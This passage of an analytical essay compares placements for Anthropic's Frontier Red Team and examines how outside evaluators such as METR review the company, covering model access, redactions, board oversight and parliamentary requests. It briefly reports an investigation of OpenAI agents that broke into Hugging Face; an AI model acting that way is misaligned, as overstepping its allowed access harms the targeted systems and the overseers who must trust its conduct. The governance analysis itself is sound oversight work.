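| Separate institute | Probably high | Medium | Medium | Medium, but encouraged | Fairly high |
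| Outside body | Uneven | High | Fairly high | High for conclusions, lower for evidence | Fairly high |

**Access to models.** A team in research works for the people who control the models, and Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment before most staff could use the model. But the red team also had very good access when it was in policy, where it monitored models during training. Its access in the Institute is probably similar, because it has published tests of Mythos models since the move.

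Outside evaluators get only the access the company agrees to give them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but UK AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Research gets the lowest rating for distance from release pressure because a technical leader may have to choose between a launch date and a tester's objection. Clark has no models to finish, but as a co-founder he still has a large interest in the company's success. An outside body can be blunter. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

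METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for its budget. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies do give it free access to models.

**Distance from advocacy.** Research teams mostly write for other researchers. In the policy organization, the red team and the lobbyists had the same boss, and Graham's testimony had the same opening as a policy colleague's. Since the split, the Institute and the lobbyists have had different heads, but the GLM-5.3 post, published six months later, carried both the red team's label and Policy's.

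Outside evaluators have opinions about policy too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for enforcing shared safety standards across the AI industry. She worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, though she wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Unlike Anthropic, METR does not sell AI models.

**Freedom to publish.** Anthropic can presumably stop any of its own teams from publishing, so all three internal placements get the same basic rating. The red team has been encouraged to publish more than most teams have, both in policy and at the Institute, but Alignment's long list of posts suggests that research would also have been a reasonable placement. An outside body can publish conclusions its host dislikes, but it may have to leave out the evidence.

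A policy organization rates high on usefulness to government because it knows which officials need a result and can help explain it to them, though it could do some of this for a team elsewhere. The Institute rates slightly lower because its staff now have to work with Public Policy as a separate department. Graham gave House members a closed briefing with a colleague from national security policy, which suggests that this is manageable.

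Outside bodies can be more useful when officials don't want to take a company's word. METR, for example, works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Government testers also have knowledge that no AI company has. Anthropic says that governments' expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modeling helps them judge particular ways of attacking a model.

The March 2026 move looks like a modest improvement, because a separate institute puts some distance between the team and the lobbyists and loses little compared with policy. The outside body is the only one of the four that does well on both kinds of distance, but it would be a poor replacement for the red team. Someone has to test models every week during training, and a company is unlikely to give many outsiders that access.

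### What the Institute and the Trust change

The March reorganization put the red team and the lobbyists under different heads, so the team now has less reason to look for evidence that helps the lobbyists. Kent would have worried about that incentive most.

The red team still works for Clark and gained no formal route to the board. Anthropic says in its research agenda for the Institute that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", for instance by changing how the company releases technology, but doesn't say there what happens if the executives disagree.

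The Long-Term Benefit Trust could provide part of the missing route, since its trustees choose most of the board and are meant to draw on the Institute's work. If Graham's team found that a safeguard was failing, the trustees might hear about it from someone other than the people who built the safeguard.

This still falls well short of internal audit. A board normally has a say in hiring and dismissing its chief auditor, and meets the auditor without other executives in the room. Anthropic hasn't announced any such protection for Graham, or said that the trustees will see the red team's findings before Clark approves them. The trustees' power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report is more secure, because it doesn't depend on what the Institute chooses to send.

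### METR inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR staff roughly the same access as employees. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

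The material Anthropic can redact includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Under earlier terms, Anthropic had more power over reviews and sometimes didn't use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company probably had little it needed to redact.

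In a deeper investigation, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. With a range that wide, readers need to see the evidence to form their own view. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

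Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, so it isn't a fair test of the narrower terms announced in October. It does show a general problem with deep access. The more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence the company may want to keep secret. The assessment is also awkward for the Institute, which in May had promised the public more detail on how AI tools were speeding up Anthropic's work.

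Cotra's essay explains that if evaluators publish only a verdict, without the evidence behind it, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a careless one, and a company can get away with hiring evaluators who are too friendly. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, has already refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that releasing the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

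The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day, December 4. Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. A confidential copy would address most of Anthropic's stated objection, since a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models.

Some critics don't think METR is independent enough. A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from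 an audit.

METR's published criticism of the February risk report is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The points about staffing and authority are harder to answer. Six people are trying to follow a company of more than 5,000. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask them to leave.

METR also reviews only some of the Frontier Red Team's subjects. Its recent reviews cover misaligned models and automated research, while the red team is best known for work on hacking and biology. Anthropic works with SecureBio on biology, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. The red team's own hacking results therefore still depend mainly on checks by CAISI and UK AISI.

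Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement at will. That right wouldn't settle who decides on redactions unless the law also gave that decision to someone outside the company.
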